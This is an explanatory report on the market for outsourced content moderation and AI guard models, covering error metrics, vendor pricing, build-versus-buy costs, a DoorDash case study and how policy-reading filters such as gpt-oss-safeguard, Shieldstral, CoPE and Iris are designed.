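# The market for outsourced AI content moderation and custom policy enforcement

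## What is outsourced and how a filter's errors are counted

Content moderation is the work of applying rules to what people post, send and see online. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the UK communications regulator, uses the term for any effort to prevent or remove certain content or make it less visible. A company can do this work with its own staff and software, or it can pay vendors to do some of it. The buyers are deployers, companies that run a platform or an AI product and use a filter on it. A filter is any automated system that judges content against rules, and the policy is the written rules with their exceptions.

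According to *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025), the market began in the 2000s, when the largest platforms moved human review to outsourcing firms that supply moderators under contract. Start-ups began selling automated detection in the mid-2010s, but many struggled because customers wanted filters tuned to their own rules and each one was expensive to build. Large language models eased this problem in the early 2020s because one model can apply a new rule written in plain language.

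### Three jobs with similar names

The oldest job is judging what users post on a platform. Ofcom found that platforms generally ban everything illegal, plus whatever else they consider harmful or unwelcome, such as spam. Rules can be specific to one kind of platform. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a filter that reads the deployer's own policy, gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

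Guard models instead check what users send to an AI system and what the system answers. Both checks are necessary because a dangerous request may get a harmless refusal, and an innocent one may get a dangerous answer. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives each request and each response 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, including biological weapons, fraud and self-harm. The filter is designed for reviewing logged conversations, while other guard models check messages during the conversation and can block them before they are delivered.

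Other rules protect the company. A bank might want its assistant to avoid giving investment advice, and *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains how to set this up. The bank names the topic, defines it in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" That question is harmless in itself and is a problem only because a bank's assistant would be answering it. *DynaGuard* (2025), a research project on filters with user-defined policies, gives the similar example of a chatbot that offers refunds, which a business may badly want to prevent but which the fixed harm categories of an ordinary guard model do not cover.

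Vendors often sell these jobs together. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filtering toxic chatbot answers and enforcing a bank's ban on investment advice as uses of a single product, and OpenAI's filter can classify forum posts as well as whole chats. A buyer still has to assess each job separately, because a filter's performance on one is weak evidence of its performance on another. For example, a filter that reliably detects questions about nerve agents may be very poor at detecting an unauthorised refund.

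### Five tasks, each of which a deployer can buy

Whatever the job, someone has to write the policy, judge items against it, act on the judgments, hear appeals and check the quality of the whole process.

Ofcom notes that published rules may lack the detail that hard cases need, so some platforms also keep longer internal guidelines, often unpublished, with more definitions, exceptions and examples. The social network Bluesky rewrote its public guidelines itself over six months of 2025 and received more than 14,000 user submissions during the process, according to its transparency report (Bluesky (2026)). A smaller company can hire consultants to draft its policies.

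Most of the work is judging content. Smaller platforms that cannot afford to build filters can buy them from vendors or from other platforms that sell theirs. In *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's professional body, describes a rough division of labour for human review. Outsourcing firms take the large, settled workflows, temporary contractors take new ones while the rules are still changing, and employees keep the high-risk investigations that may involve the police. A platform that uses an outsourcing firm plays no part in choosing the people who moderate its content. Review is also shifting quickly from people to software. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review.

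A deployer can act on a filter's judgment by removing a post, showing it to fewer people, covering it with a warning or suspending the account. Filter vendors commonly leave this choice to the deployer. OpenAI says that developers decide whether and how to use its filter's results, and AWS lets deployers choose between blocking a message and only recording that it raised a restricted topic. But deployers can also buy tools for taking action. *Handle Appeals*, a manual page from the moderation vendor Hive, describes a dashboard for acting against posts and accounts through rules and human reviewers.

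Hive supplies the same dashboard for appeals, and moderators use it to uphold or overturn the earlier decision. TSPA's *User Appeals* reports that platforms generally run appeals internally, often with the teams that handle the original decisions. They automate little of this work because appeals are meant to catch mistakes made in the rest of the process. Outside bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board hear only a small number of prominent cases.

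Quality checks mostly consist of judging things twice. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes teams that re-review a sample of past decisions, or add examples with known answers to the normal queue to see whether they are judged correctly. Outsourcing firms can run such checks on their own moderators, vendors sell dashboards for monitoring the work, and accounting firms sell audits. Checking is probably the task to be most careful about outsourcing, because a deployer that gives one firm both the judging and the checking lets that firm evaluate its own work.

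### One message, from posting to appeal

Suppose a player on a gaming forum writes "I'm going to kill you tomorrow" under a friend's post, meaning in tomorrow's game. Automated systems first compare the message with a database of known violations and find no match, so the forum publishes it. The forum also sends the text to a moderation API, a filter that runs on a vendor's servers and returns labels or scores. The filter returns a threat score of 0.83.

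What happens next depends on the forum's thresholds, the scores above which content counts as a violation. A deployer can set a different threshold for each action. This forum automatically removes anything that scores above 0.95 and sends anything else above 0.60 to a person. The message therefore joins a review queue, and other users can still read it while it waits. The wait may be long. Meta, for example, orders its queue by how likely an item is to be a violation, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm would be, and a remark with a dozen readers would rank low on speed of spread.

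Eventually a moderator at an outsourcing firm opens the message, sees a sentence that fits the forum's definition of a threat, and removes it. The player gets a notice with an appeals link and uses it to explain about the match. A second moderator reads the explanation and restores the message. That decision depended on the player's explanation. Some platforms show the appeal reviewer only what the first reviewer saw, which TSPA says makes decisions more consistent but also makes the original mistake more likely to stand.

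In an AI product the chain is usually shorter. A guard model checks the request, the AI system answers, and the guard model checks the answer. If either check finds a banned topic, AWS's product can return a message the deployer wrote in advance. Some companies use two filters in a row. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers that rarely miss anything relevant, then passes what they flag to a slower reasoning model that applies a detailed taxonomy of defined harm categories. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

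Bluesky, a mid-sized platform, ran automated detection of adult content on all images and video in 2025, while human moderators dealt with 9.97 million user reports and reviewed every appeal. Users upload about half a million posts with images or video a day, so Bluesky calculates that a 1% error rate would mean up to 5,000 mistakes a day.

### Counting the errors

"Wrong about 1%" doesn't distinguish between missing a violation and flagging something acceptable. To count either mistake, a tester needs reference labels, the judgments that the test treats as correct. Suppose the reference labels mark 100 of 1,000 items as violations, and a filter flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 acceptable items, for a total of 125. Four measures describe this result.

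- Recall is the share of real violations that the filter catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged content that really is a violation: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%.

The false-positive rate and precision both reflect the same 45 mistakes. The filter flags 45 of the 900 acceptable items, so someone who posts acceptable content has a 5% chance of being flagged each time. Those 45 items also make up more than a third of the 125 flags a reviewer works through. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all content that violates the policy. The base rate here is 10%, and the same filter would have lower precision if violations were rarer.

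Plain accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is much less useful. This filter scores 93.5%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 90%. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* argues that, for this reason, the term should mean precision and recall.

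Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The other two rows show invented but plausible numbers for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Violations caught (of 100) | Acceptable items flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
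| Middle | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 71% |
| High | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 71% |

The middle and high settings have the same F1, but the middle setting misses 20 violations and the high setting misses 40. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false positive. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* suggests that where someone faces imminent physical harm, it may be worth accepting several false positives for every false negative. A debating forum might reasonably accept more misses in order to remove fewer legitimate posts. The threshold also determines the reviewers' workload, which in this example ranges from 69 flags at the high setting to 180 at the low one.

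Real filters behave in the same way. When Ovalle and colleagues set the Iris threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. Raising the limit to 10% increased this to 88.6%, which on their test set meant 148 more harmful requests caught and roughly 86 more false alarms. They also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, by prompting it with the same policy. The two had almost identical F1 on requests, 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek, but under the 5% limit DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also removes many correct flags. Under the 10% limit it caught 87.3%, close to Iris's result. Iris's makers ran this comparison on their own benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the results show that F1 is of little use to a buyer who has a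 fixed limit on false alarms.

On a live platform, precision is easier to estimate than recall, since a tester only has to re-check a sample of flagged items. Estimating recall requires a sample of all items, most of which are acceptable. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimated both. It checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread across nine categories of harm, and found a precision of 83.7%. It then checked 1,000 random posts and found a recall of 22.2%. So Bluesky's labels were usually right, but most of what the researchers considered harmful had no label. The recall figure is probably less reliable, because 1,000 random posts may not contain many harmful ones.

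Platforms rarely publish either number. They publish counts instead, and Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows how little can be learned from them. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat. Precision can't be calculated from these counts, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal.

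Relative figures are no better. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems take down posts they shouldn't and have particular trouble with languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10% more violations. Outsiders can't calculate precision or recall from those percentages without the human reviewers' error rates. Both sides could be right, since an average can improve while the results in some languages get worse.

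## Who sells, who buys and why

A filter can be free or cost up to a cent per message, and much of the difference comes from how the sellers make their money. Cloud companies earn most of theirs by renting out computers and AI models, and they offer filters as an extra. Specialists depend on moderation for their income, and outsourcing firms mainly sell people's time.

### The sellers and their prices

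Cloud companies build filters into the services their customers already use to run AI models. AWS bills its Guardrails product by the text unit, a block of up to 1,000 characters, and charges separately for each type of check. In July 2026, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, the price page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, listed content filters and denied topics at €0.2587 each per 1,000 text units. If a bank's chatbot runs both checks on a 300-character question (one unit) and a 1,500-character answer (two units), 1,000 such exchanges cost about €1.55.

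Cloud filters used to cost more. In the United States, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a new price of $0.15 per 1,000 units for both checks, down 80% from $0.75 for content filters. Microsoft also charged $0.75 per 1,000 text records when it launched its filter (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). Google bills by the token, a unit of a few characters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 per million after that.

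AI laboratories often charge nothing for moderation tools. Mistral (2026) lists a price of "Free" for Mistral Moderation 2, a moderation API that also detects attempts to trick a chatbot out of its safety rules. OpenAI instead released gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them under a licence. Cloud companies earn money by renting the model to deployers that lack suitable computers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists the smaller of two versions at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens.

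Specialist firms sell moderation itself. Hive's *Pricing* lists text at $0.50 and images at $3.00 per 1,000 requests, and a written explanation of a text decision costs another $1.50 per 1,000. Few real customers can buy at these prices, because a self-service account can send only about 100 text requests a day by default, or five cents' worth, according to Hive's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Anyone with more traffic has to negotiate a contract.

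Other specialists charge more for text. Stream's *Moderation API pricing* lists a rate of $2.00 per 1,000 texts, with discounts of up to 75% for yearly volume commitments. Sightengine's *Simple, transparent pricing* lists plans from $29 a month for 10,000 operations, with further operations at $2.00 per 1,000. Zentropi makes policy-reading filters, which receive the deployer's written policy together with the content. Chakrabarti and Willner (2025), who work there, argue that fixed lists of harms are hard to keep up to date and fit badly across languages and cultures.

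Security and compliance firms mostly sell to companies that worry about what their own AI systems say. *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (Gillin, 2026) describes one example. ZeroDrift's software extracts rules from a company's policy documents, and the company chooses which ones to enforce. The software then checks each message an AI agent wants to send, such as an email promising a guaranteed investment return. Depending on the policy, it can suggest safer wording, recommend blocking the message or pass it to a person. ZeroDrift charges one cent per check, 20 times Hive's list price for a text. That may still be cheap for a financial firm. Checking an agent that sends 500 messages a day would cost $1,825 a year, and the firm would also get a log of every decision to show an auditor.

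Outsourcing firms negotiate their prices for human review privately, so any comparison with software prices is rough. If a moderator costs the client $10 an hour and judges 100 items in that time (both figures are assumptions), each judgment costs ten cents, or 200 times Hive's price. Software that cheap threatens the firms' main product, and they have been looking for others to sell. Bernard's *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (2023) reported that moderation revenue at TaskUs had been flat for several years, while labelling data for machine learning made up a growing share of business there and at similar firms. Wipro had begun selling the wellness services it developed for its own moderators. Avasant's *Transforming Trust and Safety Through AI-driven, Scalable, and Resilient Content Operations* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the trade, described clients as wanting AI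 tools and moderator support from the same supplier.

The groups overlap. ActiveFence started by gathering intelligence about harmful content and later built a full moderation system. Avasant now ranks it alongside outsourcing firms such as Accenture. Many newer vendors concentrate on the software used alongside the filter. Shulruff and colleagues call this "tooling", which includes moderators' work screens, managers' dashboards and programs that write reports for regulators. Tooling vendors can sell to customers regardless of which filter those customers use.

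### Why size matters to the buyer

Large companies have more reason than small ones to build their own filters, because building one costs roughly the same whether it checks a thousand messages or a billion. The company has to pay for labelled examples and for people to train and maintain the model. A vendor's bill starts near zero and grows with every message.

Computing is a minor part of the fixed cost. Hive also lets customers train their own text filters, and charges $4 per million rows that the model processes. Three training passes through 100,000 examples would cost $1.20. Uploading the examples would cost $100, and having people label them at ten cents each would cost $10,000. The engineers who notice that the filter is failing, find new examples and retrain it cost far more than any of this.

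The best evidence on whether companies build or buy their tools is thin. DSIT's *Technology and Trust and Safety*, which Deloitte researched for the UK's technology ministry in about 2024, drew on 26 interviews with heads of trust and safety, the departments that handle harmful content and conduct. It found that 83% of large platforms preferred to build their own tools, while 58% of small ones chose outside technology. The sample included only six large platforms, so 83% means five companies, and according to the report, the sample does not represent the whole sector. Still, the pattern is what we would expect given the costs.

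Large platforms usually built their own software but outsourced moderators. Every platform in the study used outside vendors for content moderation, and one large platform had three times as many outsourced staff as employees. Meta's current plans, however, would remove many of its outsourced moderators.

Privacy was one of the main reasons the interviewees gave for building their own filters. A vendor has to receive private messages to judge them, so a breach at the vendor would expose the platform's users. A platform can avoid this risk by running an open-weight filter on its own computers. It still needs engineers and servers, but it doesn't have to collect the labelled training data.

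The interviewees also complained that products on the market needed tailoring, which added cost and delay. Shulruff and colleagues point out, however, that signing a contract can be faster than finding engineers to build a classifier. This matters most to a young company that would otherwise have no filter.

Founders of tooling companies told Wright, one of Shulruff's co-authors, that the Digital Services Act had brought them fewer customers than many people had expected. Smaller platforms mostly wanted to file the right paperwork on time, so they hired consultants and auditors instead of replacing their software.

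A buyer also has to consider how hard it would be to leave a vendor. Even a simple moderation API is awkward to replace, because a score of 0.8 from one vendor may mean something quite different from a score of 0.8 from another. The buyer has to test the new filter on its own content and reset every threshold. Replacing a system that also handles appeals and reports to regulators is harder still, and Shulruff and colleagues warn that doing so can break the operations that depend on it.

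### DoorDash's SafeChat

Customers and couriers of DoorDash, a food delivery company, exchange more than 4 million chat messages a day, usually during a delivery that lasts less than an hour. Removing an abusive message the next morning would be useless, so the company wanted to check every message before delivering it. Checking each one with a large language model would have taken 2 to 10 seconds and been very expensive.

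The company started with other people's filters. Pereira (2025), in *SafeChat*, an account by an engineer who worked on the system, describes three stages:

1. A free moderation API, with its threshold set extremely low, cleared about 90% of messages as safe.
2. A fast, inexpensive language model checked the rest. After this stage only 0.2% of all messages remained in doubt.
3. A slower and more precise language model scored those messages from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If an abusive message scored 4 or more in at least two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

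Several months of this gave DoorDash about 10 million data points, which it used to train its own small model. That model replaced the first two stages, including the free API, and now clears most messages by itself. DoorDash's first training set contained only terrible messages and harmless ones, so the model learned to give almost yes-or-no answers. DoorDash then used the API's scores to add intermediate cases.

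Pereira's talk *SafeChat*, which the software news site InfoQ published in August 2026, also reports that the company has trained the small model nine times. In one case, the small model had been clearing abusive abbreviations as obviously safe, so the language model, which might have understood them, never received them. This is a general weakness of filtering with a small model first, because the second model can't catch anything the first has already let through.

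DoorDash reports that incidents involving verbal abuse fell by roughly half. This is encouraging because it measures harm to people rather than performance on a test set. But the figure compares incidents before and after the launch, so other changes at the company may have contributed to the drop. Neither account gives the system's recall or false-positive rate.

DoorDash built SafeChat's small text model and the system that connects the parts, but it buys the rest. The precise language model comes from an outside provider. DoorDash also buys its image filter, and it rejected the first one it tried after a two-week trial produced too many false positives. When DoorDash's own servers fail, a vendor's slower filter screens the chat.

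That system later became a general tool that other teams use to check things like profile pictures and possible fraud. DoorDash connects each vendor to it once, and a team can then combine vendors' filters with in-house models and test the result on past data. Pereira suggests using about 1,000 examples per test, because people asked to label more than that stopped paying attention. This should make vendors easier to replace, since DoorDash can test a new filter on old messages before relying on it.

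### When building pays

The break-even point is the volume at which a vendor's yearly bill equals the yearly cost of an in-house filter. Suppose the in-house filter costs $500,000 a year, made up of two engineers at $200,000 each and $100,000 for labelling and servers. These numbers are assumptions, not DoorDash's accounts. Pereira describes in-house calls as having no individual cost, only the cost of the infrastructure, so the sum is simple:

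break-even messages per year = yearly in-house cost ÷ vendor's price per message

At Hive's list price of $0.0005 per text, the answer is 1 billion messages a year, or about 2.7 million a day.

Providers charge for language models by the token, so the cost per request has to be calculated from its length. Suppose each request contains a 2,000-token policy and a 50-token message, and the model produces 200 tokens of reasoning and answer. With gpt-oss-safeguard on AWS, the input costs 2,050 × $0.07 / 1,000,000 and the output 200 × $0.20 / 1,000,000, or about $0.00018 in total. The general-purpose model in the comparison is Gemini 3.8 Flash, for which Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026.

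| What the deployer buys | Price per 1,000 messages | Yearly cost at 4 million messages a day | Break-even, messages a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) on AWS | $0.18 | $268,000 | 7.5 million |
| Hive, text | $0.50 | $730,000 | 2.7 million |
| Stream, text | $2.00 | $2.9 million | 0.7 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $2.29 | $3.3 million | 0.6 million |

A forum with 20,000 messages a day is clearly better off buying moderation than building it. At Hive's list price, it would pay $3,650 a year, less than 1% of the assumed cost of building.

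At DoorDash's volume, whether building saves money depends on the alternative. Building would save about $2.8 million a year compared with sending everything to Gemini, and the saving will grow in January 2027, when Google doubles the price. It would save only $230,000 a year compared with Hive and would cost more than renting gpt-oss-safeguard.

DoorDash still pays for a language model in its second stage, but its two accounts differ on how many messages reach it. According to the 2025 post, the in-house model handles 99.8% of messages alone, which leaves 8,000 a day for the language model. In the talk, the language model's share is "less than 10%", or up to 400,000 a day. At Gemini's current price, the second stage would cost about $7,000 a year in the first case and up to $334,000 in the second. Even at the higher figure, the total would be far below the $3.3 million a year for using Gemini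 on every message.

Most of that saving comes from running a cheap filter before the language model, and DoorDash could have bought a filter that did the same job for a similar price. Speed was probably the stronger reason to build one. Pereira says in the talk that the free API took seconds to respond, too long for live chat, although the earlier post had described it as fast. The in-house model answers most messages in under 300 milliseconds.

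Large customers pay less than the table shows. Stream's maximum discount would cut its price to $0.50 and raise its break-even point to 2.7 million messages a day. The figures for language models also vary with the length of the policy, and some providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

A filter's mistakes can cost a deployer more than the filter itself. Suppose a deployer pays ten cents to have a person check each flagged message, and one filter's false-positive rate is one percentage point higher than another's. With 4 million mostly acceptable messages a day, the worse filter sends about 40,000 more of them to reviewers, which costs nearly $1.5 million a year, twice Hive's bill. A deployer should therefore measure a filter's errors on its own content before comparing prices.

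### Why some filters are free

The simplest free offer is a limited amount of moderation. Moonbounce's *What's new* (2026) announced a plan that includes every feature, with the first 10,000 reviews free. Stream gives each customer $100 of credit a month, enough for 50,000 texts, and Microsoft's *content safety* price page lists 5,000 free text records a month. A small forum might never have to pay, but a growing one will probably pass the limit after it has written its rules and set its thresholds in the vendor's system, which makes leaving inconvenient.

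A free or cheap filter can help a company sell its AI models. A bank that doesn't trust its chatbot won't offer it to customers or pay for the model behind it. Google includes its filter, Model Armor, in subscriptions to Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. At full price, Model Armor costs $0.10 per million tokens screened, while Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $3.75 per million tokens written. Mistral, which also sells models, may offer its filter for free for the same reason, though it doesn't explain the price.

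Giving away an open-weight filter is more generous, since the deployer can keep using its copy whatever the maker later decides. ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open-source safety tools, has welcomed Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B to its collection as a fast filter that is cheap to run and accepts long policies. This brings Zentropi publicity and possibly customers. Zentropi also runs a hosted service. ROOST's manual page *Zentropi CoPE* explains how to connect an earlier Zentropi model to a free review tool, and the connection requires a Zentropi account. So although the model can be downloaded, the easiest way to connect it to the tool is through Zentropi.

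Vendors may also want data. Gillin reports that ZeroDrift uses paying customers' metadata and decisions to improve its model. A free API could bring in much more such data, but whether a vendor may keep and use it depends on the vendor's terms. A deployer should read those terms before sending private messages to a free service.

### How large the market is

The best-documented estimate comes from Duco, a consultancy. Bernard (2024), in *Trust & Safety for Investors*, reports that Duco identified 222 companies selling trust-and-safety services to platforms, including about 62 software companies whose main business was trust and safety. Duco then estimated how much platforms were spending on vendors and how much they might spend if vendors served the whole market. It published its method, its limitations and a spreadsheet in which readers can change the assumptions. Readers may want to change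 these because the experts Duco consulted disagreed about how much of the growth in software spending would go to vendors rather than platforms' own teams.

A philanthropic fund paid for Duco's report in order to interest investors in these vendors, and the fund's supporters included Google and Discord, which run platforms themselves. The report's count of companies is more reliable than its forecasts, but the count dates from March 2024 and leaves out most of the businesses that have since started selling checks for AI agents.

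Other figures can't be checked from what their publishers disclose. Avasant reports that outsourcing firms' revenue from this work grew by about 11.2% and that medium-sized clients now provide 41% of it. Its public summary doesn't explain how it calculated either number, and Avasant sells the full report. DSIT's report repeats a government claim that British firms have 25% of the global market for safety technology. That market extends beyond moderation to products for schools and parents, and the British government was promoting the industry at the time. The often-mentioned total of 100,000 outsourced moderators appears in Bernard's 2023 article as one conference attendee's estimate.

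Avasant also evaluated 70 service providers, which shows that a buyer of human moderation has dozens of firms to choose from. It sorted 24 of them into categories such as "Leaders" and "Innovators", based on its view of how mature and how ready for the future each firm is. The categories don't measure how often a firm's moderators or filters are right, so a buyer can't use them to tell which firm would make fewer mistakes.

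## What makes a filter customisable

Vendors call a filter customisable if customers can move a threshold, switch categories on or off, retrain the filter on their own examples, or supply a written policy. These methods differ greatly in the rules they can express. For instance, a forum for an online shooting game might allow talk of violence but ban talk of cheating. Thresholds and category switches can't express that rule unless the filter already has a category for cheating.

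### One rule, four methods

The forum also wants two exceptions. Nobody may threaten a real person, and players may complain about cheaters. Four messages show what the filter has to get right:

- The forum allows "We're going to slaughter your whole squad tonight", which is about the game.
- It bans "I know which school you go to and I'll be waiting outside", which is a real threat.
- It bans "My aimbot still works after the patch, message me for the link". An aimbot is a program that aims for the player.
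- It allows "The guy who beat us was using an aimbot, please ban him", which is a complaint.

Suppose the forum buys a fixed-policy filter, which was trained on one policy and reports a score for each category in it. The squad message gets a violence score of 0.9 and the school message gets 0.7. If the forum raises its violence threshold to 0.95 to let the squad message through, the school message, which is a real threat, gets through too. Both aimbot messages score close to zero in every category. A threshold only changes how readily the filter flags the harms it was trained to detect.

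Switching off the violence category has much the same effect, unless the vendor has a separate category for threats that the forum can leave on. There is still no category for cheating. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what several filters let customers change. Llama Guard, an open-weight guard model from Meta, has 14 categories. Customers can exempt content from any of them, but structural changes require retraining. LlavaGuard, an image filter, has nine categories and lets customers adjust the rules inside them but not add new ones.

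Retraining can express the whole rule. The forum collects messages, labels them and trains a filter on the result. OpenAI points out that a filter trained this way isn't given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the forum supplies many aimbot offers and few complaints about them, the filter may learn that the word "aimbot" is a violation. The rule is also slow to change, because if the forum later decides to allow cheats in single-player games, it has to relabel the affected examples and train again. Retraining can still be worthwhile. OpenAI found that filters trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform its own policy-reading filter.

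With a written policy, the forum would describe the ban and both exceptions in a paragraph and send it with each message. Allowing single-player cheats would take one more sentence. AWS's denied topics work similarly, but a 200-character definition has room for the ban and little else. A written policy can express almost any rule, though the filter may not follow it.

### How the filters work

gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It receives the forum's policy and a message, works through which rules might apply, and gives a verdict. For the complaint about the aimbot, the reasoning might note that the player is reporting a cheat and not offering one.

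OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model was given policies and content to label and rewarded when its judgments matched those of human experts. This method doesn't require anyone to write example explanations for the model to copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, and it fits on one high-end data-centre GPU. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

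Shieldstral is a smaller open-weight filter from Mistral, with 3 billion parameters, and it writes no reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a request with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question, and the content. The forum might ask, "Does this message offer a cheat or explain how to use one?" A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and Shieldstral uses only the scores for "yes" and "no", written here as z_yes and z_no:

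s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The score, s, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 63%, "no" 27% and all other words 10%, then s = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. The default threshold is 0.5. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) suggests that deployers can also rank content by score, for instance to decide what reviewers see first.

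Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. Most came from public datasets with incompatible labels, which the team converted into yes/no questions. A filter trained this way could easily learn to answer "yes" to anything harmful, whatever the question. To prevent this, the team paired the same text with different questions. For example, the correct answer for a message about setting fire to a house while people sleep is "yes" if the question is about physical violence, but "no" if it is about a closely related harm that the message doesn't contain. For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one.

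On one of the team's own tests, a version of the model trained only on public data caught 46% of violations, and adding the generated examples raised this to 95%. Precision fell from 91% to 76%, so the model was now flagging too much acceptable content. Averaging several versions of the model raised precision to 92% but lowered the share of violations caught to 86%.

Zentropi's CoPE receives a whole policy and a text, and answers with a single 0 or 1. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on the same content labelled under conflicting policies, a method they call Contradictory Example Training. An insult might be a violation under a broad policy on hate speech and acceptable under one that bans only violent threats against certain groups. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get one of the labels wrong, so it has to use the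 policy text.

The team began with a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. It then wrote four variations of each, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects it also made small changes to the definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which produced 15 to 25 policies per subject.

Contradictory labels are useful for training only if each policy gives a clear answer. The team therefore had a language model reword each moderate policy and its stricter and more permissive variations without changing their meaning. An AI labelling tool applied both wordings to the same texts, and people inspected the texts on which the labels differed. The team revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This saved a great deal of human labelling, but consistent labels from one AI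 tool are weaker evidence of clarity than agreement between people.

The team also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The forum would probably do better with a ban on posts that "offer, link to or explain a cheat" than with one on posts "meant to encourage cheating". CoPE's makers tested it only in English.

By contrast, the AI company Reflection trained one policy into its filter, Iris Content Guard, so a deployer sends only the conversation. Ovalle and colleagues started from a language model with 32 layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. They tested how well each layer's output predicted violations and found that layer 18 did better than the last one, so they removed the final 14 layers. They also replaced the part that writes words with two sets of 14 outputs, one for the user's request and one for the AI system's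 response. Each output scores one category independently, so a message about making a weapon to hurt someone can score highly in several.

Iris was trained on about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of language models, plus about 107,000 with probabilities from a larger model. The panel's labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Anyone who deploys Iris therefore adopts Reflection's policy as the panel applied it.

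None of Iris's 14 categories covers cheating in games, and Iris doesn't accept instructions, so the forum can't give it a rule about aimbots. To add a fifteenth output, the forum would have to download the open weights and retrain the model.

### What each design gives up

| Filter | Can it take a new written rule? | Output for each item | Explanation | Control of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
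| gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Reasoning, then a verdict | Written reasoning | Weak |
| Shieldstral | Yes, as a yes/no question | One score | None | Good |
| CoPE | Yes | 0 or 1 | None | None by default |
| Iris | No | 14 scores | Category only | Good, and separate for each category |

The amount of computing a language model does is roughly its active parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes. In the example from the cost comparison above, the policy is 2,000 tokens, the message is 50, and the reasoning and answer are 200. Iris processes only the message. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard does about 50 times as much computing as Iris. CoPE does about 115 times as much, because it uses all 9 billion of its parameters for every token of the policy. Shieldstral does about twice as much if its instruction and question together take 50 tokens, but a forum that wants separate answers about 20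 rules has to run it 20 times.

Servers can reduce these differences by processing the policy once and storing the result. CoPE would then need only about 3 times as much computing as Iris, and gpt-oss-safeguard about 6 times. Ovalle and colleagues calculated a gap of 2 to 3.2 times between Iris and other dedicated safety filters on their own benchmark. Short chat messages are an especially bad case for a filter that writes long answers.

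Writing also takes time, because a language model produces its tokens one after another. CoPE writes only one token and answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on images. It took 0.12 seconds to answer directly and 13 seconds with written reasoning. In some cases OpenAI avoids making users wait by running its internal reasoning filter in the background and intervening afterwards if it finds a violation. A forum could do the same, but other players might see the aimbot link before the filter catches it.

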